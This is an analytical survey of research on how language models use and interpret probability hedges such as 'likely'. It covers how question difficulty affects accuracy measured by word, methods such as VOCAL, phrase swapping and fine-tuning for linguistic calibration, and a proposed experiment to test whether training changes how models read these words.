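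The researchers also found that a word's accuracy varied less between sets for the more accurate models (correlation −0.88). They measured variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a standard deviation of 10 points counts as 0.20 if the word's mean accuracy is 50%, but as 0.125 if it is 80%. More accurate models therefore tend to look steadier even if the accuracy of their words varies by as many points.

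### How the questions change the result

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, so that when its internal confidence is 70%, for example, it is right 70% of the time. It writes "likely" with a fixed probability at each of three confidence levels: 0.3 at 50%, 0.8 at 70%, and 0.3 at 90%.

If this model answers 1,000 hard questions, with 50% confidence on 600, 70% on 300 and 90% on 100, it writes "likely" 180, 240 and 30 times respectively, or 450 times in all. Of those 450 answers, 90 + 168 + 27 = 285 are right, which is 63%. If it answers 1,000 easy questions, with 50% confidence on 100, 70% on 300 and 90% on 600, it again writes "likely" 450 times, but 345 of those answers are right, which is 77%.

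The general formula is:

accuracy of w = sum of P(c) × P(w | c) × a(c) ÷ sum of P(c) × P(w | c)

- P(c) is the share of questions on which the model's internal confidence is c.
- P(w | c) is how often the model writes the word w at that confidence.
- a(c) is how often it is right at that confidence.

Only P(w | c) describes how the model uses the word. The mix of questions determines P(c), and a(c) depends on how well the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The table adds a second word and a second model, also perfectly calibrated:

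| Word | Used at 50% | Used at 70% | Used at 90% | Right on hard set | Right on easy set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, "likely" | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 63% | 77% |
| Model A, "possible" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 60% | 80% |
| Model B, "likely" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 55% | 63% |

A researcher who used the hard questions to estimate how often model A's "likely" is right would be 13 points off on the easy ones. In the real data, switching to another question set raised the average error by about 10 points, and a change in difficulty could explain an increase of that size.

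The order of Model A's two words also reverses, with "likely" answers correct more often than "possible" answers on the hard questions but less often on the easy ones. The model gives "possible" answers at every level of confidence, so their accuracy depends more on the mix of questions than that of "likely" answers. Rank correlations can therefore be low even if a model's use of every word stays the same.

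Finally, model B's "likely" has the same accuracy on the easy questions as model A's has on the hard ones, even though model A uses the word for a probability of 90% and model B never does. Models that mean different things by "likely" can therefore have the same accuracy, and a model's accuracy can change with the difficulty of the questions even if it means the same thing by the word.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that difficulty matters. The correlation between a word's accuracy and the model's overall accuracy on a question set averaged 0.76. They interpret this as more evidence that the models' grasp of the words is fragile, but a model that used the words the same way on every question set would also show such a correlation. Model A's overall accuracy, for example, rises from 60% to 80% between the two sets, and the accuracy of its "likely" rises too. Accuracy by word can't distinguish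 the two explanations, so the correlation doesn't prove that the real models' use was stable either. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the usual idea of verbal confidence, which concerns the meaning of the hedge.

They also compared an easy set of maths questions with a hard one. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.38 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.26 for Mistral 7B. They consider both values low, but the same models averaged only 0.12 and 0.11 across all pairs of sets. Changing the subject may therefore change the order of the words more than changing the difficulty does, although two models are too few to be sure.

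### The same problem in people

Psychologists encountered this problem in studies of human confidence long before language models existed. In *A model for realism of confidence judgments*, Ferrell (1995) assumes that a person choosing between two answers has an internal sense of how much better one is. In this model, the person divides the range of that sense into intervals at fixed cutoffs and gives a different response for each interval, which can be a number such as "70%" or a phrase such as "very likely".

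In Ferrell's worked example, someone who gets 75% of the questions right overall is right 71% of the time when they answer "70%". With the same cutoffs, their "70%" answers would be right 58% of the time if they got 60% of the questions right overall, and 84% of the time if they got 90% right. The reason differs slightly from the one in the invented example, because here the same inner feeling is less reliable on harder questions, so a(c) changes too.

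Ferrell supports this with an experiment in which people judged rings with small or large gaps. They were right 67% of the time with small gaps and 79% with large ones. The two sizes came in random order, so people had no cue to adjust their cutoffs. The cutoffs Ferrell fitted separately for each size hardly differed, although the accuracy of the responses did.

People often seem more overconfident on hard tests than on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, proves that nearly all judges will show it, including those who are perfectly calibrated on each question. If f is average confidence on a test and d is the share of right answers, overconfidence is f − d, and its covariance with accuracy across tests is:

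cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

Across tests, confidence minus accuracy is negatively correlated with accuracy whenever confidence varies less than accuracy does. Giving each hedge a fixed value tends to reduce the variation in confidence, because "likely" then counts as the same confidence on every test. So if a model's hedges look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, that is only weak evidence of what the hedges mean.

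### Learning a value for each hedge

Duan and colleagues first tried interpreting models' hedges by what people mean by them. They built their table of 115 expressions from studies that had used different scales. For "likely", one study reported a mean of 0.72 and another reported a range from 0.55 to 0.85, which Duan and colleagues entered as its midpoint, 0.70. They also rescaled ratings from a seven-point confidence scale to run from 0 to 1. Mixing scales may explain why "absolutely certain" has a value of 0.920 in the table, the same as "almost certain" and lower than "certain" at 0.962.

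They then scored each answer by averaging the human values of its hedges, and checked whether right answers scored higher than wrong ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 for guessing). With the human values, AUROC was above 0.5 in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths, at 0.41, where wrong answers tended to have more confident hedges than right ones.

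Their method, VOCAL, replaces the human values with values learned from a model's own right and wrong answers. Each hedge i gets a value c_i between 0 and 1, and an answer's score s is the average value of its hedges. VOCAL looks for the values that minimise this loss:

loss = average over answers of [−z × log(s) − (1 − z) × log(1 − s)]

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With natural logarithms, a right answer with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while a wrong answer with the same score adds 2.30. Confident wording on wrong answers therefore lowers the values of those hedges.

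Many hedges are rare, so VOCAL adds a smoothing term that penalises different values for similar phrases:

smoothing = γ × sum over pairs of W_ij × (c_i − c_j)²

W_ij is the similarity of phrases i and j, and γ, set to 0.005, controls the strength of the smoothing. By default, the similarity is the share of three-item sequences that the two phrases have in common, though Duan and colleagues call it semantic. If the items are letters, as they probably are for such short phrases, this compares spelling. "Likely" and "unlikely" would then have a similarity of 0.67, "likely" and "very likely" 0.44, and "likely" and "probable" zero. The smoothing would pull "likely" towards "unlikely" but not towards "probable". Because γ is small, this hardly matters for common hedges, but it could matter for rare ones, which the smoothing is meant to help.

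VOCAL raised GPT-4o's score on school maths from 0.41 to about 0.6. The table compares it with the better of two methods that use the token probabilities of a single answer:

| Questions | Model | Better token-probability method | VOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | GPT-4o | 0.575 | 0.573 |
| Trivia | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.627 | 0.645 |
| Science exams | GPT-4o | 0.663 | 0.700 |
| Science exams | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.568 | 0.717 |
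| Hard maths | DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.567 | 0.715 |
| Hard maths | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.580 | 0.679 |

VOCAL also often matched methods that compare five sampled answers, although several of them did better on trivia. Once VOCAL has learned the values, it needs only one answer and no access to token probabilities, so it is a practical way to spot doubtful answers.

### Are the learned values meanings?

Duan and colleagues also make a larger claim in their abstract, that VOCAL allows a "direct, marker-level comparison of confidence semantics between humans and LLMs". VOCAL assigns 0.000 to GPT-4o's "likely" and 0.355 to its "very likely", which people put at 0.853. If these learned values were what the words meant, GPT-4o would be using "likely" for things it considered impossible.

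VOCAL's values, like accuracy by word, depend on how difficult the questions are and how well the model detects its own errors. For example, suppose every answer contains one hedge, there is no smoothing, and k of the n answers with "likely" are right. The loss is then smallest when the value of "likely" is k ÷ n, which is its accuracy by word.

Sparse data makes this worse, because a hedge that appears once, in a wrong answer, gets a value near zero. This probably explains some of the strangest results for GPT-3.5. On medical questions, "likely" had a value of 0.997 and "highly probable" 1.000, but "highly likely" had 0.008. On science questions, "not certain" (0.960) had a higher value than "almost certain" (0.880).

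A hedge's value also depends on the hedges that appear with it. If answers with only "I think" are right 90% of the time, the best value for "I think" is 0.9. If "likely" appears only in answers that also contain "I think", and those answers are right 50% of the time, the two values must average 0.5. "Likely" then gets 0.1, even though half of the answers containing it are right.

Some of the expressions, such as "because" and "can", aren't hedges, yet in GPT-4o's results they have the same value as "very likely", 0.355. If GPT-4o writes "because" more often on questions that are hard for it, the word can help predict errors without expressing doubt. The prompt could also have affected the results, since it gave the model a list of uncertainty expressions and told it to use some in its answer. A model's hedges are less informative if it has to use them even when it is sure.

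The published values for GPT-4o are also all multiples of 1/31 (0.355 is 11/31, for example), a pattern that a free fit would be unlikely to produce. The researchers may have processed the values after fitting them, perhaps by converting them to ranks. In that case, 0.000 would mean only that "likely" ranked last.

VOCAL's success at spotting errors doesn't settle the question either, because a word can predict errors whatever it means. Values learned from one model also worked for others, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.72, and Duan and colleagues infer that models express uncertainty in much the same way. But all these tests used the same science dataset. If several models write "typically" on the same difficult topics, its value will transfer even if they don't share its meaning. A better check would be to learn the values on science questions and test them on another model's legal answers.

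### Separating confidence from knowledge

Two models that write "likely" only when their internal confidence is 70% can still differ in how often they are right, if one is overconfident.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, can measure this difference. It treats answering correctly and telling right answers from wrong ones as separate abilities. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes a ratio of the two that adjusts for the difficulty of the task. A value of 1 means the model's confidence is as informative as expected from its accuracy, and a lower value means it is less informative.

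*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) tested what happens when models skip the half of the questions they are least confident about. Models with more informative confidence generally gained more accuracy, but their final accuracy depended mainly on how accurate they were at the start. High accuracy for "likely" may therefore reflect a model's overall accuracy on the subject rather than careful use of the word.

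### Comparing hedges with internal confidence

Liu and Cohan avoid part of the problem by ignoring whether the answers are right. They average the internal confidence behind each hedge instead. In the formula above, this replaces a(c) with c:

average confidence of w = sum of P(c) × P(w | c) × c ÷ sum of P(c) × P(w | c)

Their May 2026 study covers 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets. They measured the gap between a model's average confidence when it uses a hedge and its confidence in new sentences with that hedge. Averaged over the models, the gap was about 0.12 within a dataset and 0.20 across datasets. These figures aren't comparable with Liu and colleagues' calibration errors, because they also include the ordinary variation in confidence between sentences with the same hedge.

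Much of the apparent stability in the order of the models' hedges came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Liu and Cohan first counted the absence of a hedge as a hedge, and the rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. When they excluded unhedged sentences, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13, including from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5 and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B.

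The averages for individual words in Qwen3 32B show how much the dataset matters:

| Hedge | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | Less-known people and works (PopQA) | Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Science exams (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
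| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The average for "likely" ranges from 0.57 to 0.96 across datasets, while the difference between "likely" and "possibly" within a dataset is usually much smaller. "Possibly" has a higher average on science exams than "likely" does on short factual questions, so these averages can't be read as the words' meanings.

The table also suggests that the model uses "likely" and "probably" consistently and in much the same way. The two words are within 5 points of each other in all 11 datasets, which would otherwise be a strange coincidence, since the mix of confidence levels differs so much between datasets. "Likely" is also above "possibly" in every dataset, and above "might" in all but one. The low rank correlation for Qwen3 32B may therefore come partly from near-synonyms that swap places over a point or two. Comparing two words on the same questions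 is safer than comparing one word across different questions.

Measuring internal confidence removes the effect of a(c), so a model can no longer look bad just because its confidence is misplaced. But the mix of questions still affects the average. The invented model A is perfectly calibrated, so the average confidence behind its "likely" matches its accuracy, at 63% on the hard questions and 77% on the easy ones. In the real data, for all 13 models, the average confidence behind a hedge rose with the model's accuracy on the dataset, with correlations from 0.07 to 0.70.

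The estimate of confidence can also be wrong. Qwen3 32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, but its internal confidence in that sentence was estimated at 1.00. The model's confidence in the birthplace may really have been high, making the hedge unnecessary. But the model may also have expressed the same uncertainty in all 20 repeated answers used for the estimate, which would count as perfect agreement.

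### Holding confidence fixed

A better measure would be how often the model writes "likely" within each band of internal confidence. For model A, these rates are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3 on both sets of questions. A researcher who needs a single number can weight the bands equally, which gives an average confidence behind "likely" of 70% on both sets.

Liu and Cohan already do something similar for a different purpose. They score how well a model's hedges, as people would read them, match its internal confidence, and they average over ten bands of confidence so that models with different mixes of high and low confidence can be compared fairly. Their data contain the confidence and the hedge for each sentence, so they could also calculate how often each hedge appears in each band.

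Estimating how often a model uses a word within one band takes more data than a simple average. Of 1,000 hard questions, only 100 fall in the 90% band, and model A writes "likely" on about 30 of them. The estimate of 0.3 would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Measuring rarer hedges would take many more questions, or a set chosen to include enough from every band.

If the pattern still changed between datasets, that would be much better evidence that the model uses "likely" differently in different subjects. Even a stable pattern wouldn't be a membership function, though, because it only shows how often the model picks the word. To learn how well the word fits, a researcher would still have to ask the model.

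## Does training for calibration change what the words mean, or only which words are chosen?

Developers can train a model until the answers it calls "likely" are right about as often as readers expect. This training changes which words the model uses, but nobody seems to have measured whether it also changes how the model interprets them.

When a model's "likely" becomes more accurate, at least three things could have changed:

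- Its internal confidence. The model may have become better at judging its own answers, or simply better at answering.
- Its word choice. The model may now write "likely" at a different level of confidence.
- Its reading of the word. The model may now take "likely" to stand for a different probability, even when someone else writes it.

Take an invented model that writes "likely" when its internal confidence is 80%, but is right only 60% of the time at that confidence. Training raises the accuracy of its "likely" answers to 80%. This could happen in three ways:

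| | Confidence when it writes "likely" | How often it is right | What it takes Maria's "likely" to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| After, if its confidence changed | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| After, if its word choice changed | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| After, if its reading changed too | 95% | 80% | 95% |

If training changed the model's confidence, the model is no longer overconfident and uses "likely" as before. If training changed only its word choice, the model is still overconfident but uses "likely" only for answers to which it assigns a very high probability. If training also changed how the model interprets the word, it treats "likely" as meaning 95% both when reading it and when choosing it.

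The difference hardly matters to a user who only reads the model's answers, but it matters when the model has to interpret the word itself. Suppose that after training, the model writes "likely" when it is 95% confident but still interprets the word as 80%. If the user asks how sure it was, it may reread its answer and say 80%. If training has also changed its interpretation to 95%, it may overstate the risk when it summarises a doctor's letter that calls a complication likely.

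### Swapping one phrase for another

Some methods leave the model alone and edit its answers, so only the choice of words can change. (VOCAL changes even less, since it only assigns new values to the hedges.) Wang and colleagues replace one phrase with another. They start with a list of phrases, each with a Beta distribution for its meaning, and a set of answers that they know to be right or wrong. For each pair of phrases, they work out how the calibration error would change if phrase l replaced phrase k:

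cost(k → l) = (ECE after the swap − ECE before) ÷ share of answers with phrase k

In an invented example that gives each phrase a single probability instead of a distribution, a model writes "very likely" (85%) on 60 of 100 answers and gets 42 of those (70%) right. It writes "maybe" (50%) on the other 40 and gets 20 right. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 = 9 points.

- Replacing "very likely" with "likely" (70%) brings the ECE down to 0, so the cost is (0 − 9) ÷ 0.6 = −15.
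- Replacing "maybe" with "likely" raises the ECE to 17 points, so the cost is (17 − 9) ÷ 0.4 = +20.

The first swap is worth making and the second isn't. To choose all the swaps together, Wang and colleagues use optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving quantities between places at the lowest total cost:

total cost = sum over pairs of T(k, l) × cost(k → l) + penalties

T(k, l) is the share of answers in which phrase l replaces phrase k. For example, the solution might change 30% of a model's uses of "likely" to "maybe". The penalties discourage large changes in how often each phrase appears.

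The researchers first tried this on radiologists, using 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports. They treated the X-ray report as the prediction and the more detailed CT report as the truth. For edema (excess fluid), the method recommended writing "may" instead of "present" or "likely". A radiologist can follow this advice without changing what they understand any of these words to mean.

They then tested three language models from 2024. These are the calibration errors before and after the swaps:

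| Model | Science exams, before | After | Common misconceptions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

The swaps helped wherever a model was poorly calibrated, but on the questions about misconceptions they probably did little more than make every answer sound less confident. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). After the swaps it was 0.21 for all three models, which got about a third of these questions right. Using a model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer would score 0.22 or 0.23, so the new phrases revealed little about which answers were right.

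GPT-4o supplied both the 12 phrases and their distributions. This list gave better calibration than distributions fitted to a survey of people, so a human reader might see larger calibration errors.

### Rewriting the whole answer

Swapping single phrases ignores any other hedges in the same answer. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, have a second model rewrite the answer instead:

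1. Estimate the confidence in an answer, for instance by sampling 20 answers and counting how many agree.
2. Correct the estimate with a formula fitted to answers already marked right or wrong.
3. Look up the five hedges in a lexicon whose distributions are closest to the corrected one.
4. Give these hedges to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which rewrites the answer to match them.

The correction in the second step is:

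corrected confidence = σ(w × logit(estimate) + b)

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p ÷ (1 − p), and σ turns the result back into a probability. With w = 1 and b = −0.98, an estimate of 80% becomes 60%.

To build the lexicon, the researchers collected hedges from several language models and put each into about 20 sentences that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home." Three small models then scored how confident each sentence sounded, using some human scores as a guide. On sentences that people had also scored, the two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.85.

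Across five answering models, rewriting based on agreement among repeated answers cut calibration error by an average of 45% to 59%, depending on the dataset. When the researchers fitted the correction on one dataset and applied it to another, the average reduction was 30% to 62%. Without the lexicon, GPT-OSS-20B had to generate its own hedges, and the confidence expressed in its wording followed the target less closely.

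The three small models that scored the lexicon also scored the rewritten answers, so the gains apply to those models and might be smaller for human readers.

Neither method changes the answering model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so its internal confidence and its interpretation of "likely" stay the same. But if the edited answers remain in the conversation, the model's later input will include hedges it didn't generate, and it may not interpret them as intended.

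### Fine-tuning on hedged answers

Fine-tuning does change the weights, so in principle it could affect all three. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes an attempt to change only word choice. The researchers sampled ten answers from a model to each of 5,654 questions about less-known people and works. An answer's confidence was the share of the other answers that didn't contradict it. They then added a hedge from a fixed table of human meanings:

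| Confidence | Hedge |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | impossible |
| 10–20% | almost impossible |
| 20–30% | unlikely |
| 30–40% | somewhat doubtful |
| 40–55% | possible |
| 55–70% | likely |
| 70–80% | quite likely |
| 80–90% | very likely |
| Over 90% | certain |

Finally, they fine-tuned the model on its own hedged answers. They included the rare answers as well as the common ones, so that the model would learn the hedges without learning to prefer different answers.

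Tuning raised the score of OLMo 2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78 on a measure of how well its hedges match its internal confidence, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no relationship. Asking the original model to hedge when unsure raised its score to 0.58. The tuned model did almost as well on two question sets it hadn't trained on.

The researchers also checked whether tuning changed the model's answers. They sampled 20 answers per question before and after tuning and grouped them by content. The mix of answers differed only a little more between the original and tuned models than between two batches from the original model. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 points, depending on the question set and how the researchers added the hedges. So the model's internal confidence probably changed little, while its word choice changed a lot. The researchers don't report asking the tuned model what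 the words mean in other people's sentences.

A second set of hedges, including "maybe", "good chance" and "highly probable", worked slightly better, with a score of 0.80. GPT-5 scored the hedges, and for this test the researchers also changed the examples they gave it to match the new set. The result shows that a model can learn to follow more than one table, but not that it understands the words as the tables define them.

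The tuned model learned some odd hedges. In one version, 34% of the answers contained "impossible" and another 20% contained "almost impossible". When asked who directed a film, the model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley had. A person would more naturally say "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but I'm really not sure." The model uses "impossible" to mark a weak guess, although the word ordinarily denies a claim. If this kind of training can change how a model interprets words at all, "impossible" would be a good word to check.

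### Would code names work as well?

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, used a similar method on two sizes of Google's Gemini 1.0. They asked the model whether its own answer was true, took the probability of the token "true" as its confidence, and corrected this using answers they had already graded. They then chose the hedge from a table based on the University of Illinois survey, in which "likely" covers 75% to 86%.

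The tuned models were well calibrated on new questions, especially when the hedge came after the answer. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that a hedge placed earlier can influence which answer the model gives. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) provides some evidence for this. GPT-3 was right 63% of the time when an expression of uncertainty came first and 80% otherwise. A change in word choice can therefore affect accuracy even if the model has learned nothing new about the questions.

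Chaudhry and colleagues measured calibration by using the same table in reverse, so "likely" counted as the middle of its range, about 80%. This tests whether the model follows the table. The scoring would have worked just as well if they had replaced every hedge with a code name in both the training data and the table.

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to label its answers to arithmetic questions with one of five confidence levels. They first called the levels "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest". They then tried "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom", and the names worked very slightly better. Since "john" has no meaning as a probability, a model can learn when to write a label without any earlier understanding of it.

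When Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to give percentages, it seemed to use only numbers that had appeared in its training data, so it may have learned a list of labels rather than a general way to express confidence. GPT-3 is an old model, however, and newer ones may generalise better.

### When the answers change too

Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 200 questions, each paired with 40 hedged answers by larger models. They chose the strength of the hedges to match how much Qwen's own answers varied. The small model that they had trained on human scores then turned the hedges into numbers:

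| Qwen3 8B | ECE, SimpleQA | AUROC, SimpleQA | ECE, NQ-Open | AUROC, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Original, asked to hedge when unsure | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

Fine-tuning helped on both question sets, but on SimpleQA, the source of the training questions, asking the original model to hedge helped more. (The tests excluded the 200 training questions.)

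This training may have changed more than the hedges. The larger models had the correct answers when they wrote the training sentences, so the training also taught Qwen to give correct answers, including some it may not have known. That could affect its answers to other questions and its confidence in them. Tao and colleagues didn't set out to separate these effects, and they don't report testing how the tuned model interprets hedges.

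Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs that give readers accurate expectations. They first fine-tuned it on summaries of many sampled paragraphs, in which the confidence of each claim reflected how often it had come up. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. After reading a paragraph, a simulated reader assigned probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and the model's reward was:

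reward = log(probability that the reader gives to the correct answer)

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the one the model favours is right 65% of the time. Readers take "likely" to mean 65% and "almost certain" to mean 95%. The average reward for each wording, with natural logarithms, is:

- "likely": 0.65 × log(0.65) + 0.35 × log(0.35) = −0.65
- "almost certain": 0.65 × log(0.95) + 0.35 × log(0.05) = −1.08

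"Likely" receives a higher reward, so training pushes the model towards the word that readers understand correctly. Readers' interpretation determines which word is best, and the model's own interpretation has no direct effect.

The trained model gave both simulated and human readers better-calibrated expectations than a version trained only to be factual, with similar or higher accuracy. The reinforcement learning stage improved accuracy as well as calibration, so the answers changed along with the hedges. The model's paragraphs also mix probability words with figures such as "75% confidence", and some of the improvement may come from the figures. Band and colleagues tested how well readers understood the model, not how the model understands others.

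### Turning hedging up inside the model

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, changed how much a model hedges without any fine-tuning. They worked with its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They recorded these at the end of questions that the model answered with a lot of doubt, and at the end of questions that it answered with very little. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction:

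direction = average activations before doubtful answers − average activations before confident answers

They scaled this direction to a standard length and added a multiple of it to the model's activations while it answered. This made the answers more doubtful, while subtracting the direction made them more confident. Directions from three different question sets were very similar and interchangeable.

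A model's hedging was only loosely related to how much its repeated answers disagreed. The correlation averaged 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.60 for Llama 3.1 70B. Ji and colleagues then added the direction to answers they expected to be wrong, adding more when an answer sounded too confident for the amount of disagreement. The correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.76.

For the 8B model, confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% of all answers to 22.3%. About two thirds of this drop came from the model refusing to answer, and the rest from adding doubt to answers that were still wrong. Correct answers also fell slightly, from 48.5% to 46.4%.

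These results suggest that how strongly a model hedges is partly separate from its internal confidence. They don't show what happens to the meaning of individual words, because the researchers scored the overall doubt in each answer. One could test this by adding the direction while asking the model what Maria means by "likely". If its answer didn't change, the direction would seem to affect only how the model writes.

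### The missing measurement

In all of these studies, something other than the trained or steered model turned its hedges into numbers:

| Study | Who or what read the hedges |
|---|---|
| *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* | GPT-5, with examples |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | The training table, in reverse |
| Tao and colleagues | A small model trained on human scores |
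| Band and colleagues | Simulated readers and people |
| Ji and colleagues | An auxiliary language model |

This makes sense if the goal is to inform users, but it shows nothing about how the model interprets probability words. A brief search in late 2026 found no study that measured this interpretation before and after calibration training.

The search also found no such comparison between base models, which are trained only to continue text, and chat models, which are trained further to follow instructions. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) compares the two kinds, but it measures the probabilities they give to possible answers in problems with stated numbers. The chat versions usually put more of their total probability on the relevant answers. Chaudhry and colleagues found that the base versions of Gemini were better at judging whether their own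 answers were true. This is evidence about internal confidence, and base models could still interpret "likely" the same way chat models do.

A short round of fine-tuning seems more likely to change which probability words a model chooses than how it interprets them, but this is only a guess. The training examples cover only the model's own answers, and the experiment with "john" and "sam" suggests that a model can learn when to write a label without relying on its meaning. A model can also interpret these words differently from how it uses them, as GPT-5.4 nano did in the round-trip test by Petridis and colleagues. But there are also reasons to expect its interpretation to change. A model learns what "likely" means from text that contains the word, and thousands of hedged training answers are more text of this kind. Reading and writing also use the same weights, so training one could affect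 the other.

### How to test it

An experiment could fine-tune three copies of one open model. Two would learn to hedge their own answers with the same words, but using different tables to match words to probabilities. One would use "likely" for probabilities of 55% to 70%, as in faithful uncertainty tuning, and the other for 75% to 86%, as in the table by Chaudhry and colleagues. The third would train on the same answers without hedges, to show the effect of fine-tuning alone.

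The original model and all three copies then take the same tests:

- Reading: measure the membership function for "likely" in other speakers' statements, such as Maria's claim about her boss's pets.
- Word choice at stated probabilities: set a number-to-word task with a fixed list of words.
- Hedging on its own answers: count how often the model writes "likely" in each band of internal confidence. This also shows whether its confidence or accuracy has changed.

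The main evidence would come from comparing the two copies with different tables. The middles of their bands for "likely" are 18 points apart (62.5% and 80.5%), which gives a simple measure of how far the training carries over to reading:

carry-over = (peak for the 75–86% copy − peak for the 55–70% copy) ÷ 18

If "likely" peaks at 75% for both copies, the carry-over is 0 and the training hasn't affected how they read the word. If it peaks at 62.5% for one and 80.5% for the other, the carry-over is 1. Peaks of 72% and 78% would give 0.33, meaning about a third of the difference carried over. If fine-tuning in general lowers the numbers a model gives, both peaks fall and the difference between them stays the same.

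The three tests together would show what kind of change took place:

| Own answers | Stated probabilities | Reading | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | Same | The model learned a habit that applies only to its own answers |
| Changed | Changed | Same | It learned a new rule for picking words but understands them as before |
| Changed | Changed | Changed | The word now means something different to the model |
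| Same in each band of confidence | Same | Same | Any gain in accuracy by word comes from its confidence or its answers |

Words that never appear in the training hedges can serve as controls. "Probable" and "slim chance" make a useful pair because people treat "probable" as a synonym of "likely", while "slim chance" means something very different. If the model's ratings of "likely" and "probable" shift together and its rating of "slim chance" doesn't change, the new meaning of "likely" has probably spread to its synonym. If all three ratings shift, the model may have changed how it uses the rating scale.

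The training could also include a made-up word, "plorable", used for 70% to 80% in place of "quite likely". The original model may guess a meaning because the word looks like "probable", so its reading needs measuring first. If a copy's reading of "plorable" in Maria's sentence then moves towards 75%, the copy has applied something it learned from using the word in its own answers to reading someone else's.

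The reading test should use different sentence patterns from the training data, or the model may repeat a familiar pattern. A tuned model may also hedge its ratings ("It is likely that the answer is 70"), so asking which of two probabilities better fits a word would be safer than asking for a number. The researcher should repeat the training several times with different random seeds, since two runs on the same data can produce slightly different models.

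None of this requires much computing. With faithful uncertainty tuning, preparing the data took about 15 hours, and tuning one model took about two and a half hours on a single graphics processor. Comparing existing base and chat versions would take even less, but chat training changes so much that we couldn't attribute a difference in how they read the words to calibration.
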